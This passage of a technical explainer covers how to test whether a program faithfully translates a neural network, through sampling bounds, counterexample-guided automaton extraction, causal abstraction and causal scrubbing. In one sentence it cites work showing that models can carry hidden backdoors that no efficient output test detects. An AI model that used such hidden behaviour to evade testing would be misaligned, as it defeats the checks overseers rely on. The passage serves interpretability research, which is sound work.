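Ranking weights by size sometimes works, though. One transcoder unit responds to Chinese text, and its largest weights are all helpful, linking it to Chinese punctuation and fragments of Chinese characters. Ranking by effectiveness is also imperfect. For a unit that responds mainly to the ends of French words, it moved some irrelevant links to Arabic script down the list, but harmful weights remained mixed with helpful ones near the top.

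Weights can also be misleading when their effects cancel out. One unit is active on line breaks in computer code, but its largest positive weights come from position numbers. Position information reaches the unit both directly and through attention, and the sum of the two contributions is roughly constant. Reading only the direct weights would suggest that the unit tracks position. In one of the D-RASP programs, two lines with large position-based scores also mostly cancel each other for ordinary tokens.

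These findings support pruning by causal effect, as D-RASP does, over deleting small weights. Removing the 70 per cent of virtual weights with the least effect raised the model's prediction error by only 0.01 nats. Removing 85 per cent raised it by 0.1 nats and still left about 50 million weights, roughly 17 times the number of parameters in the original model. The researchers suspect that a better choice of units than their transcoder's would allow a sparser description.

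## Comparing outputs: random tests, counterexample search and unfamiliar inputs

The simplest way to check a candidate translation is to run the program and the network on the same inputs and count the disagreements. This needs no access to the weights. One counterexample proves a translation unsound, but the value of a long run without disagreements depends on how the tester chose the inputs.

### What a clean sample proves

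Suppose a tester draws inputs at random, and the program and the network disagree on a fraction *p* of the inputs drawn in this way. One input shows no disagreement with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* independent inputs show none with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−*pn*). If *p* were ln(1/δ)/*n* or more, a clean run would therefore have a probability of at most δ. After *n* tests without a disagreement, the tester can conclude with confidence 1 − δ that

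*p* < ln(1/δ)/*n*

For 95 per cent confidence, δ is 0.05 and ln(1/δ) is about 3. Ten thousand tests with no disagreements then put the disagreement rate below about 0.03 per cent, and three million put it below about one in a million. The formula doesn't depend on the network's size, so the bound is the same for a large language model and a network with two units.

The bound never reaches zero, though. Suppose a domain has N equally likely inputs and the program is wrong on exactly one of them. The disagreement rate is 1/N, and the tester needs about 3N random tests to have a 95 per cent chance of finding the error. For binary strings of 20 symbols, that is about 3.1 million tests. There are only 1,048,576 such strings, so running each of them once takes about a third as many tests and shows for certain whether the program is right on all of them (a later section covers exhaustive checks).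 Random tests are therefore better suited to establishing a high match accuracy than to establishing soundness, which takes far more of them.

The tester also has to choose the program before drawing the sample. If someone tries 100 programs on the same 10,000 inputs and keeps one that matches the network on all of them, there are 100 chances for a lucky match, and the bound rises to ln(100/δ)/*n*, or about 0.08 per cent. Choosing the shortest D-RASP program that reaches 90 per cent match accuracy carries a similar risk, unless a fresh sample confirms the score.

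The bound holds only for the distribution the tester sampled from, and this is its most important limit. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) defines an explanation as a simpler model estimated from finitely many queries about the system, and it requires the researcher to specify the distribution of queries, the explanations allowed and the measure of error. By that standard, a claim of 99.97 per cent agreement is incomplete until the researcher names the distribution.

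For example, suppose a network correctly recognizes simple email addresses among strings of ten characters, each a letter, a digit, "@" or a full stop. Only about one such string in a million ends in ".com", ".net" or ".co." followed by two letters. A program that always answers "no" has about a 99 per cent chance of passing 10,000 uniformly random tests, even though it is wrong about every address. The bound is correct, because the disagreement rate is below 0.03 per cent, but it doesn't show whether the program can recognize an address.

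Random tests can also miss inputs near the boundary between two answers, because such inputs can be rare. In a student project, *Learning Interpretable Code Explanations of LLM Behavior*, Tey and Jiang trained language models to write short Python programs from examples of inputs and outputs. One of their targets was a known program that turns marks into letter grades, and a typical mistake was to put the line between A and B at 90 instead of 93. If marks are whole numbers from 0 to 100, the two programs differ on only three of them, and a test of 100 random marks misses all three about one time in twenty.

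Tey and Jiang also fitted programs to the answers of Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google language model far larger than any other network in this section. A program with thresholds for price, floor area and distance from a school matched the model's answers on whether to buy a house in 87 of 100 held-out cases. With so few cases, the true rate of agreement could be anywhere from about 79 to 92 per cent. The figure is also hard to judge without a baseline, since a program that always outputs "no" would match the model whenever its answer is "no".

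### Searching for counterexamples

A tester can do better by searching for disagreements than by waiting for random inputs to reveal them. The best-known method for networks that accept or reject strings alternates between building a program, in this case a finite automaton, and searching for inputs on which it disagrees with the network. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017) developed this method for recurrent networks in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*. These networks read a string one symbol at a time and update a list of numbers, called the state vector, after each symbol.

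The automaton comes from L\*, an algorithm Angluin published in 1987. L\* uses two kinds of query. A *membership query* checks whether the network accepts a particular string, which can be done by running the network. An *equivalence query* checks whether a proposed automaton accepts the same strings as the network. If it doesn't, the answer must include a counterexample.

Suppose a network accepts a string only if every symbol is 1. L\* finds by membership queries that the network accepts the empty string and "1" but rejects "0", so the automaton needs at least two states. Nothing observed so far distinguishes "1" from the empty string, so the arrow for 1 returns to the accepting state, while the arrow for 0 leads to the rejecting state. The network rejects both "00" and "01", so both arrows from the rejecting state return to it. Every arrow now has a destination, so L\* submits the two-state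 automaton in an equivalence query. If a flaw in training had made the network accept "0110", that string would be a counterexample, and L\* would use it to add a state.

If both kinds of query get correct answers, L\* finds the smallest automaton that accepts the same strings as the network. But answering an equivalence query requires knowing whether the program is behaviourally sound, which is what the tester set out to learn. Nobody can establish this by running the network, because there are infinitely many strings to check.

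Weiss and colleagues approximate the answer with a second automaton, built from the network's state vectors. They divide the space of possible vectors into regions, starting with only one, and treat each region as a state. The procedure follows the network from its starting vector and uses one sample vector per region to record where each symbol leads. It also follows the L\* automaton along the same strings, shortest first.

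If the network and the L\* automaton give different answers for a string along the way, the procedure returns that string as a counterexample. The L\* automaton can also conflict with the region automaton. Suppose strings *u* and *v* lead to the same region but to different states of the L\* automaton. The L\* automaton has no superfluous states, so for some ending *s* it accepts one of *us* and *vs* and rejects the other. The region automaton gives *us* and *vs* the same answer, so at least one of the automata is wrong. The procedure runs the network on both strings to find out which. If the L\* automaton is wrong, the string that exposed it is a counterexample. If the L\* automaton is right, the region contains vectors that behave differently, and the procedure splits it in two.

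Every counterexample found in this way is genuine, because the network's own answer differs from the automaton's. Every state in the L\* automaton is also there because some actual string required it. But the search ends when the two automata agree, and they may both be wrong in the same way. Weiss and colleagues acknowledge that this agreement doesn't guarantee equivalence with the network. The risk is greatest at the start, when the regions are so coarse that a tiny automaton can agree with them. To reduce it, they supply one accepted and one rejected string in advance and make the first split large.

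They tested the method on 54 randomly generated languages, using two-layer recurrent networks (GRUs and LSTMs). In 36 cases it extracted exactly the automaton that had generated the training data. In one case it extracted a two-state automaton that matched the network poorly.

### Networks that had passed every test

Weiss and colleagues compared their guided search with random sampling on two networks trained to recognize balanced parentheses in strings that also contained letters. Each network had two layers of 50 units and classified all of its roughly 44,600 training strings correctly. They gave L\* up to 400 seconds per network and answered its equivalence queries either by guided search or by testing up to 1,000 random strings of each length.

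| Network | Counterexamples from | Match with network on training strings | Deepest nesting handled |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRU | Random sampling | 87.12% | 2 |
| GRU | Guided search | 99.98% | 8 |
| LSTM | Random sampling | 94.19% | 3 |
| LSTM | Guided search | 99.98% | 8 |

For the GRU network, random sampling found two counterexamples and guided search found ten. One of the ten was a string with unbalanced parentheses that the network wrongly accepted. That string refutes "accepts exactly the balanced strings", which would have been an obvious candidate translation of the network, with about 44,600 agreements in its favour.

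An LSTM network trained on simple email addresses did worse. It was right on all 40,000 training strings and all 2,000 test strings, but within seconds the guided search showed that the network also accepted "25.net", "5x.nem" and "2hs.net", none of which contains an "@". Random sampling found no counterexample in 400 seconds beyond the one supplied at the start. These errors are consistent with the sampling bound, because 2,000 tests without an error only put the error rate below 0.15 per cent, and only for the mixture of generated and altered addresses in the test set.

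The guided search showed that the obvious translation of the email network was wrong, but it didn't find a better one. After about three minutes, L\* produced an automaton with 134 states whose accuracy on the training strings was close to random, and the search ran out of time while refining it. Weiss and colleagues suspect that no small automaton describes what this network does.

In a 2016 experiment, Gorman and Sproat trained a network to normalize numbers, for example by turning digits into words. It made no errors on 22 million training examples or on 2.2 million more used during development, but it made occasional errors on a final blind test of 240,000. Taken at face value, 2.2 million tests without an error put the error rate below 1.4 in a million, so more than one error in the blind test would have been surprising. The experimenters may have used the development examples to choose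 among versions of the network, or the blind test may have come from a slightly different distribution. Either would violate the assumptions behind the bound.

Better searching can't remove the problem entirely. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) shows that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, networks can have hidden behaviour that no efficient test of their outputs will find.

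### Extraction from transformers

Transformers have no state vector that changes with each symbol, so the method needs some adjustment to work on them. In *Automata Extraction from Transformers*, Zhang, Wei and Sun (2024) first trained a recurrent network to imitate the transformer's answers and its final internal vector, then extracted an automaton from the recurrent network. They tested this on BERT-type transformers, which read a whole string at once and classify it, using 16 languages and about a thousand strings for each. For eight languages, the transformer, the recurrent network and the automaton agreed on every string.

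The result for parity, the language of strings with an odd number of ones, is much harder to interpret. The transformer was right on 50.1 per cent of the strings, no better than guessing. The stand-in agreed with the transformer on only 49.9 per cent, but the automaton extracted from the stand-in agreed with the transformer on 99.6 per cent. If all these figures come from the same strings, the automaton disagrees with the stand-in about half the time, so accurate extraction from an accurate stand-in can't explain its high agreement with the transformer.

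One possible explanation is that the transformer gives almost every string the same answer. It would then be right about half the time, since half the strings in the data are accepted and half rejected, and an automaton that always gives that answer would match it on almost every string. Zhang and colleagues regard match rates of 69 to 76 per cent on four other languages as informative because they are well above one half. The fairer comparison is with an automaton that always gives the transformer's more common answer, which may match it on far more than half of the strings.

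Adriaensen and Maene (*Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples*, 2024) object that Zhang and colleagues' automaton describes the stand-in and not the transformer. They extract directly from the transformer, using the numbers just before its final output step as the state vector. The result is a Moore machine, an automaton that gives an output label at every state instead of only accepting or rejecting. Their transformers had one layer, four attention heads and a width of 16. They trained these on strings of 32 symbols and tested them on strings of 100.

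The method recovered the intended machine in all three training runs for five of the seven languages. For parity, it recovered the intended machine, "odd number of ones", in two runs out of three. That machine may be a sound translation of the parity networks for short strings, but it is wrong for strings of 100 symbols. On average, the networks were right for only the first 17 symbols of a test string. Over the last ten symbols, the extracted machines agreed with the networks only 49.6 per cent of the time, averaged over the three runs. The search had started with short strings, where network and machine agreed, and in two runs it had stopped within a quarter of a second.

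Adriaensen and Maene also show how a scoring rule can hide disagreements. In a common version of the task, the network predicts after each symbol which symbols may come next, and the scorer treats a string as rejected as soon as it contains a symbol the network has ruled out. Later predictions don't affect the score, so a network can score 100 per cent on whole strings without having learned that a string stays invalid once it has broken the rules.

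### States that depend on the observer

The states of an extracted automaton are not necessarily states of the network, as Kolen warned early on in *Fool's Gold*. Two automaton states count as the same only if they lead to the same outputs for every possible sequence of later inputs. The extraction methods that Kolen criticized grouped state vectors that were close together, but close vectors don't always lead to the same later outputs.

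One of Kolen's examples is a system that doubles a number between 0 and 1 at every step and drops the whole-number part of the result. Its output is A, B or C depending on whether the number is in the lower, middle or upper third. Whether the system starts at 0.300 or 0.301, it gives the same output at the start and after each of the first seven steps. After the eighth step the two numbers are 0.8 and 0.056, so the outputs are C and A. Choosing closer starting numbers only delays the split, because the gap doubles at every step.

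Recurrent networks can behave in the same way. Kolen follows a thousand starting points, all within a ball of radius 0.01, through a network with three state units. The points give the same output at first, fall on both sides of the output boundary by the seventh step, and spread over the full range of the network's states by the fiftieth. Dividing this range into finitely many regions never gives true states, however small the regions are, but a method that groups nearby vectors can still return an automaton.

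Kolen's other argument uses a white dot on a spinning bicycle wheel. At regular intervals an observer writes *r* if the dot is on the right and *l* if it is on the left. The record consists of runs of *r* followed by runs of *l* of almost the same length. Because the number of *l*s depends on the number of *r*s, describing such runs from wheels turning at many different speeds requires a *context-free grammar*, which is more powerful than any finite automaton. If the observer divides the circle into three parts instead of two, describing the records requires a *context-sensitive* grammar, which is more powerful still. The wheels are the same, so the difference in complexity comes from the way the observer records them.

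The method of Weiss and colleagues avoids part of this problem because it tries to match the network's own yes-or-no answers and uses the regions only to find strings to run on the network. But the automaton it produces can still have a structure that the network lacks. No finite automaton accepts exactly the balanced strings, since nesting can be arbitrarily deep, and in the bracket experiments each counterexample led to an automaton that handled one more level. The search on the LSTM network timed out with an automaton that handled eight levels. That number depends on when the search stopped, so it doesn't show that the network has an eight-level bracket counter.

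### Agreement with the network and accuracy on the task

Adriaensen and Maene report a case in which fidelity and accuracy, the two measures that Zhou contrasted, gave opposite results. They trained three networks on the language of strings made only of ones, using only strings that belong to the language, so the networks never saw a 0 in training and in effect learned to accept everything. On the test strings, the networks scored zero at the final positions, and the extracted machines matched them on 100 per cent. The machines therefore scored perfectly on fidelity even though they are useless for the task.

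A surrogate can also match a network well and still lose most of what makes the network useful. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) trained small networks to predict quantities such as medical insurance costs, then fitted two weighted sums of the inputs for each network. One, the linear surrogate, was fitted to the network's predictions, and the other, the linear baseline, to the real data. R² measures the fit and is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for a model no better than always predicting the average.

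The network for the insurance data had two hidden layers of 32 and 16 units. The surrogate's fit to the network was 0.92, but its fit to the real costs was only 0.67, compared with 0.87 for the network and 0.78 for the linear baseline. The surrogate had missed the nonlinear part of the network's calculation, which gave the network its advantage over a linear model.

The surrogate's worse score is to be expected, because the baseline is by definition the linear model with the smallest squared error on the data it was fitted to. The size of the gap is harder to explain. If both linear models were exact best fits on the same data, the difference of 0.11 between 0.78 and 0.67 would equal the part of the network's own error that is linear in the inputs. The network's total error is only 0.13 on this scale, so nearly all of it would have to be linear, and a simple correction would remove that part.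 Some of the gap probably comes from how the models were fitted, or from testing them on data they weren't fitted to.

In Eshbaugh's other main experiment, a network with a single hidden layer of 128 units predicted Californian house prices after training only on the middle 80 per cent of incomes. On those incomes, the surrogate's fit to the network was about 0.65, and its typical error in predicting prices was 0.199 higher than the network's. For the highest tenth of incomes, the fit was again about 0.65, but the surrogate's typical error was 0.086 lower than the network's. The network's predictions had become much worse at high incomes, and the cruder surrogate happened to do better. This does not make the surrogate a better translation, because each price that it gets right and the network gets badly wrong is a counterexample.

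### Unfamiliar inputs

The house-price surrogate fit its network about as well at high incomes as at middle ones, but in the lowest tenth of incomes the fit fell from 0.65 to 0.29. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) studied this kind of failure in transformers in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*. A simplified version of a transformer can match the original almost perfectly on familiar inputs and still fail to match it on new ones.

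Their main networks had two layers, one attention head per layer and a width of 32. The training data was 200,000 strings of nested brackets, with 20 types of bracket and up to ten levels of nesting. The task was to predict the correct closing bracket. The networks appeared to solve it in two stages: the first layer computes the nesting depth at each position, and the second uses that depth to attend to the most recent bracket still open.

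Friedman and colleagues simplified the second layer's attention in three ways. The first method, singular value decomposition (SVD), finds the directions in which the head's queries and keys vary most over 1,000 training strings and discards the rest. The second groups the queries and keys from those strings into clusters and replaces each query or key with the centre of its cluster. The third uses no data and gives all the attention to the highest-scoring position instead of spreading it over several.

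They then compared the simplified networks with the originals on three kinds of test string. The first kind repeated patterns of opening and closing brackets from training, but with different bracket types. The second had new patterns, and the third had deeper nesting than any training string. The original networks were perfect on the familiar patterns, almost perfect on the new ones, and right on about 75 per cent of the deeper strings.

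With SVD, networks simplified to four dimensions out of 32 agreed with the originals nearly 100 per cent of the time on familiar patterns, but differed considerably on new ones. A version with eight dimensions failed on many strings with 11 or 12 levels that the original handled correctly. Versions simplified by clustering had similar gaps. Relying on these simplified versions would have led someone to underestimate how well the original network handles new inputs.

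The third method, attending only to the highest-scoring position, led to the opposite mistake. The simplified network matched the original on familiar and new patterns, but was slightly more accurate on deeper nesting. At those depths, the original sometimes gives the right bracket the highest score but still answers wrongly because it spreads attention over other positions. The simplified network doesn't have this flaw, so studying it would not reveal one of the reasons the original fails. The results also show that matching the original on one kind of unfamiliar input doesn't guarantee a match on another.

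The data-based methods probably failed because they keep whatever varies most in the sample. Friedman and colleagues found that the simplified queries and keys captured coarse features, such as whether the nesting depth was odd or even. These features may be enough to find the right bracket in familiar patterns, while new patterns require finer distinctions between depths, which account for little of the variation. Fitting the simplification to a wider range of strings might help, but these methods may still discard an important feature if it is weakly represented.

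The same effect appeared in somewhat larger networks, with four layers and four heads per layer, trained to predict the next character in Java code. Friedman and colleagues simplified one head at a time and measured how often the prediction stayed the same, counting only characters that the original network predicted correctly. Agreement was consistently higher on Java than on JavaScript, PHP and Go. The worst case was a head that seems to work as an induction head, copying names that occurred earlier in the code. When it was simplified, agreement on repeated words was 75 per cent in Java and as low as 61 per cent in the other languages.

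The gaps were small for spaces and keywords, which a network can often predict from nearby characters. Java code with deeper nesting showed no visible gap, perhaps because real code contains other clues about which bracket comes next. The failures therefore seem worst where the network has to use one feature precisely, as an algorithm would. All these networks are small, and each experiment simplified only one component. Friedman and colleagues expect that simplifying a whole circuit at once might produce larger gaps.

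If a program is meant to cover only familiar bracket patterns, a string with 12 levels of nesting doesn't refute it. But people often want a translation in order to predict what a network will do in new situations, and then the program must cover those too. *Position* (2026), a paper on the study of training, recommends choosing unfamiliar inputs on which the proposed mechanism should still work but a rival shortcut should fail. For example, the rule for matching brackets still applies to new bracket patterns, while a shortcut based on odd and even depths may fail on them.

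Another test compares how the outputs change when the input changes. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) does this for language models, to find out when a model with public weights can stand in for one with secret weights. It removes one word at a time from a question and measures the effect on each model's output probabilities. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the models' agreement score was 0.719 for their answers but only 0.168 for the effects of removing words. Two models can give the same answer while relying on different words in the question. This test needs only output probabilities, so it also works on models that outsiders can't inspect. But a question with a missing word is an unfamiliar input and may have side effects, and the paper warns that removing words may not be a suitable test for claims about circuits.

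## Comparing internal steps by intervention

Two programs that compute the same function give the same output on every input, so no comparison of outputs can separate them. On Boolean inputs, the two-unit network N(x, y) = ReLU(x + y) − 2·ReLU(x + y − 1) has at least three exact translations:

- The formula |x − y|.
- Program C, which sets *count* to x + y and *both* to x AND y, and returns *count* − 2 × *both*.
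- Program O, which sets *either* to x OR y and *both* to x AND y, and returns *either* AND NOT *both*.

Any of them will do for someone who only needs the network's answers on those four inputs, but the choice matters to someone who wants to edit the network. Suppose an engineer switches off the right-hand unit, so that it always gives 0. The corresponding edit in C and O sets *both* to 0. At (1, 1), the edited network gives 2. C also gives 2, but O gives 1, and the formula |x − y| has no step that corresponds to the edit.

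The choice also matters for inputs outside the tested domain, such as (0.5, 0.5), where the formula is wrong. C doesn't cover that input, because AND is defined only for zeros and ones. But a reader who knows that *both* stands for the right-hand unit can look up how that unit works, replace x AND y with max(0, *count* − 1), and get the right answer.

### Alignment maps and interchange interventions

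*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) treats the network and the program as two causal models. A causal model is a list of variables, each with a rule that computes its value from other variables. An *intervention* fixes some of the variables at chosen values, overriding their rules, and the remaining rules run as usual.

An *alignment map* assigns each variable of the program a group of units in the network and a function that turns the group's values into a value of the variable. The groups can't overlap, and the map may ignore some units. In the example, the left-hand unit stands for *count* in C and for *either* in O, and the right-hand unit stands for *both*. The function for *count* leaves the unit's value unchanged. The function for *either* leaves 0 unchanged and turns 1 and 2 into 1.

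Together these functions give a rule τ that translates a complete state of the network into a complete state of the program, and a rule ω that translates interventions. The program is a *causal abstraction* of the network if

τ(state of the network after I) = state of the program after ω(I)

for every intervention I that ω can translate. Mathematicians call this a commuting diagram. A tester who intervenes on the network and translates the result must end up in the same place as one who translates the intervention and applies it to the program.

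The tester usually knows what the inputs and outputs stand for, but not the intermediate states. Geiger and colleagues work out what these stand for by running the network and the program on the same inputs and pairing the intermediate values that occur together. The pairing fails if one state of the network would have to stand for two different values in the program. This rules out a program that computes x − y and then drops the sign, since the hidden layer has the same state for (1, 0) and (0, 1), while x − y is 1 for the first and −1 for the second.

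The pairing covers only states that some input produces, so the tester can intervene only with those states. In an *interchange intervention*, the tester runs the network on a *source* input, records an internal value, and substitutes it for the corresponding value during a run on a *base* input. The tester then makes the corresponding swap in the program and compares the outputs. *Interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of swaps after which the outputs agree. If the source and base are the same input, the swap changes nothing, and the measure reduces to match accuracy.

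If a sample of swaps contains no failures, it bounds the failure rate only for the distribution from which the tester drew the swaps, just as a sample of inputs does. There are also many more swaps than inputs, since a domain of a thousand inputs has a million pairs of base and source for each variable. Geiger and colleagues describe graded versions of the commuting condition that average the discrepancy over a distribution of interventions, which corresponds to match accuracy. They also mention taking the largest discrepancy instead, which corresponds to soundness.

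### The test on the two-unit network

With (1, 0) as the base and (1, 1) as the source, we replace the first internal value at the base with its value at the source. In the network, the left-hand unit becomes 2 and the right-hand unit stays 0, so the output is 2. In C, *count* becomes 2 and *both* stays 0, so the output is also 2. In O, *either* is 1 at both inputs, so the output stays 1.

Ordinary inputs put the two units in only three states. Swaps can produce six:

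| Left unit | Right unit | Network | C | O | Network above 0.5? | O above 0.5? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | no | no |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | yes | yes |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 | yes | yes |
| 0 | 1 | −2 | −2 | 0 | no | no |
| 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | no | no |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | no | no |

Swapping one value at a time, with every combination of base and source, gives 32 interventions. C matches the network on all 32 and O on 20, so O has an interchange intervention accuracy of 62.5 per cent. O's accuracy rises to 100 per cent if the tester records only whether the output is above 0.5.

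O is a correct account of the yes-or-no answers, but it is coarser than C because it merges the counts 1 and 2 into a single value. Geiger and colleagues discuss the choice of how much detail to include using the philosopher Stephen Yablo's example of a bird trained to peck at anything red. If the target is crimson, naming crimson as the cause is misleading, since the bird would have pecked at scarlet too. Likewise, when *both* is 0, the network answers "yes" to a count of 1 or 2, so *either* is the better name for the cause. But someone who uses the network's numerical output in another calculation needs C.

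A comparison by intervention still depends on the tested domain. *Small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability*, an online post, describes a hypothetical system with two inputs that are always equal in the tested domain. Only the first affects the output. A program that identifies the second as the cause still satisfies the post's version of the commuting condition, which requires interventions only on intermediate variables. But the program makes wrong predictions when the two inputs differ. One commenter suggests adding the condition "the inputs are equal" to the program. The post's author replies that this would make the predictions correct but wouldn't make the program a good account of the mechanism.

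### Values spread over several units

The example network stores *count* in one unit and *both* in another, but trained networks often spread a value over many units and use each unit for several values. Early work on causal abstraction had to guess which alignments to test. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* points out that a tester who guesses wrong may miss a structure that is there.

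Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate this with a tiny network for x AND y. Its two hidden values are the inputs rotated by 20 degrees:

h₁ = x cos 20° − y sin 20°

h₂ = x sin 20° + y cos 20°

The network outputs "true" if h₁ + h₂ − 1.8 is above 0, which is right for all four Boolean inputs. The obvious program stores x and y in two variables and returns their conjunction. Suppose the tester matches the first variable with h₁ and the second with h₂, then copies the first value from a run on (1, 1) into a run on (0, 1), in both the program and the network. Both of the program's variables are now true, so it returns "true". In the network, h₁ is 0.60 and h₂ is 0.94, so the total is −0.26 and the output is "false". The program fails the test because the two outputs differ.

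If the tester first rotates the pair (h₁, h₂) back by 20 degrees, the new coordinates are x and y. Swapping x and then undoing the rotation gives a total of 0.08, so the network also answers "true", and the error was in the alignment rather than the program.

A *distributed interchange intervention* rotates a layer's list of numbers, swaps some of the rotated coordinates and rotates the result back. *Distributed alignment search* finds the rotation by gradient descent, adjusting it to make the network's outputs after the swaps agree with the program's as often as possible.

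The search looks for a rotation that makes the program pass, so the tester needs to check the score on new pairs of inputs. A rotation of 256 numbers has 32,640 adjustable angles, compared with one for a rotation of two numbers. Rotations are still a limited class of maps, and a later section covers what happens when the map can be any function.

Geiger and colleagues tried the search on two tasks. In the first, a simple feed-forward network received two pairs of objects and had to output "true" if the objects were equal in both pairs or in neither, and "false" otherwise. The program compares the objects within each pair, then compares the two results. The search found an alignment with 100 per cent interchange intervention accuracy.

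In the second, they fine-tuned a pretrained language model on pairs of sentences that differed in one word, such as "dog" and "mammal", to decide whether the first sentence implied the second. A program with a variable for "the first word implies the second" also reached 100 per cent. But Geiger and colleagues could split the part of the network's state that stood for this variable into two smaller parts, one for each word. The network was storing the two words there, rather than whether one implied the other. Swapping both words also swaps the relation between them, so the test gives the same result in either case. They found no such split in the equality network.

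### Causal scrubbing

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) tests a candidate translation with swaps that should leave the network's performance unchanged. A hypothesis consists of a graph of the network's computation, a simpler graph of the program's computation, and a mapping from each step of the program to a part of the network. It doesn't have to include a translation between the values in the two graphs.

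Under a hypothesis of this kind, if part of the network stands for a step of the program, the tester may replace its activation with the activation from any input on which that step has the same value. For example, if a unit is supposed to check whether the first number in a list is above 3, its activations on (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4) should be interchangeable. If a part has no counterpart in the program, the replacement activation may come from any input.

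The algorithm makes as many of these replacements as it can at once. It picks a random reference input and works backwards from the output. For each part of the network that matters, it draws a random input that gives the corresponding step of the program the same value as the current input does, then repeats this for the parts that feed into it. Parts that supposedly don't matter get their activations from unrelated inputs. The final output therefore combines activations from many different inputs.

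The score compares the average loss, or prediction error, of three versions of the task:

recovered loss = (L_shuffled − L_scrubbed) / (L_shuffled − L_original)

L_original is the loss of the unmodified network, L_scrubbed is its loss after the replacements, and L_shuffled is its loss when the correct answers are shuffled. A score of 100 per cent means the replacements did not increase the loss on average.

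For the two-unit network, with the absolute error on "exactly one input is on" as the loss, the original loss is 0 and the shuffled loss is 0.5. Under O, *either* is 1 at (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), so the left-hand unit can take its value from any of these, giving 1, 1 or 2. The right-hand unit never changes, since it equals *both*. At (1, 0) and (0, 1), the scrubbed output is 1, 1 or 2, with an average error of 1/3. At (1, 1) it is −1, −1 or 0, with an average error of 2/3, and at (0, 0) it is always right. The average error over the four inputs is 1/3, compared with 0.5 for the shuffled network, so O recovers a third of the loss. Under C, no allowed replacement changes a value, so C recovers all of the loss.

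Many researchers test whether a part of a network matters by replacing its activation with zero or an average. Redwood Research argues that this can put the network in a state it never reaches in normal use, and that it removes variation the rest of the network would normally receive. Testers can avoid both problems by swapping in activations from other inputs, one part at a time. The pruning in D-RASP decompilation also removes variation, because it replaces connections with trained constants.

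### Brackets and induction heads

Redwood Research first applied the method to a small transformer that decides whether a string of brackets is balanced. Its hypothesis was that two attention heads check that the string starts with an opening bracket and has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, while a third head checks that the nesting depth never becomes negative. The recovered loss was 88 per cent when the hypothesis also included where the first two heads get their information, 84 per cent when it instead included where the third head gets its inputs, and 72 per cent when it included both.

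The most detailed hypothesis scored lowest, but it also contained the most claims and allowed the most replacements, combining up to 51 different inputs in one run. A vaguer hypothesis can score higher simply because it allows fewer replacements. A hypothesis under which everything matters would allow no replacements, so it would score 100 per cent without explaining anything.

The second network was a language model with two attention layers and no MLPs. Redwood Research used it to test the standard account of induction heads, which is that they find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict the token that followed it. On web text chosen so that this would often help, the account recovered only 35 per cent of the loss. The score rose to 86 per cent after the researchers let the head compare three consecutive tokens, let more information through from the first layer, and added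 a rule for three first-layer heads that attend to repeats of the current token. Part of that rise came from letting more information through, which restricts the network less. Still, although the simple mechanism served well as a translation of a D-RASP copying network, the low first score suggests that it leaves out much of what an induction head does in ordinary text.

### False hypotheses with perfect scores

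Scheurer, Phil3 and colleagues (2023), in *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*, tested the method on small artificial computations whose steps they knew. It did well on a computation that adds four digits in a fixed order. Among 24 hypotheses about the order, the correct one had a loss of 0, and incorrect hypotheses had higher losses the further their order was from the real one.

Scrubbing did badly when errors cancelled out. In one example, a computation adds up a list whose last entry is 1 or −1, then wrongly adds 2, so every answer is 2 too high. The false hypothesis is that the last entry doesn't matter, so scrubbing replaces that entry at random. Half the time the new entry equals the old one and the error is still 2. Otherwise the error is equally likely to be 0 or 4. The average error is therefore still 2, so the false hypothesis recovers 100 per cent of the loss.

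The average squared error would have revealed the problem, because it rises from 4 to 6. Scheurer and colleagues recommend looking at the loss on individual inputs. Another remedy is to compare the scrubbed outputs with the network's original outputs instead of with the correct answers. Half of the scrubbed outputs differ from the originals by 2, which a measure of fidelity would detect. Zhou's distinction between fidelity and accuracy also applies here, because a replacement that corrects one of the network's mistakes lowers the loss even though it misrepresents the network.

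Scheurer and colleagues' other example of cancellation is less convincing. The computation returns the first of two random bits, and the correct answer is 1 when exactly one bit is on. The false hypothesis is that the computation returns the second bit. They report a recovered loss of 100 per cent, but the original, scrubbed and shuffled losses are all 0.5, so Redwood Research's formula gives 0/0.

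Scrubbing can also accept a hypothesis that is too coarse to be informative. If a hypothesis treats a whole sorting routine as one step, a perfect score doesn't show whether the network uses quicksort or mergesort. A reply under *practical pitfalls of causal scrubbing* adds that splitting quicksort into several steps would let scrubbing tell them apart, because the hypothesis would then fail on a network that used mergesort. The appendix to *Causal scrubbing* acknowledges that the method's rules even allow a tester to rewrite a function as a lookup table. Interchange interventions have the same weakness. If a single variable stands for the entire hidden layer of the two-unit network, a swap just produces the output for the source input, so any behaviourally sound program passes.

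Redwood Research lists further limits. If two features always occur together in the data, scrubbing can't show which of them the network uses. A hypothesis can also score too well if it leaves out a part of the network that works against the behaviour under study, because scrambling that part's activations can improve performance.

The method's developers later became more doubtful about their numbers. In a comment under the original post, one of them regrets having thought that the recovered percentages were easy to interpret, and says a score near 95 per cent would have been more persuasive. In a later review, Buck Shlegeris, a co-author who may also have written that comment, describes the main contribution as negative results that helped persuade the team to stop working on interpretability. Shlegeris doubts that anyone has produced a very faithful explanation of a network beyond toy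 size, and recommends judging methods by how much they help with practical tasks.

### Four axioms from program analysis

*Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues, 2025) proposes a test that also compares the intermediate values directly. The idea comes from *abstract interpretation*, a technique for analysing software without tracking every exact value. For example, an analyser that keeps only the sign of each number can still conclude that the product of two negative numbers is positive. Geiger and colleagues show that abstract interpretation is a special case of causal abstraction.

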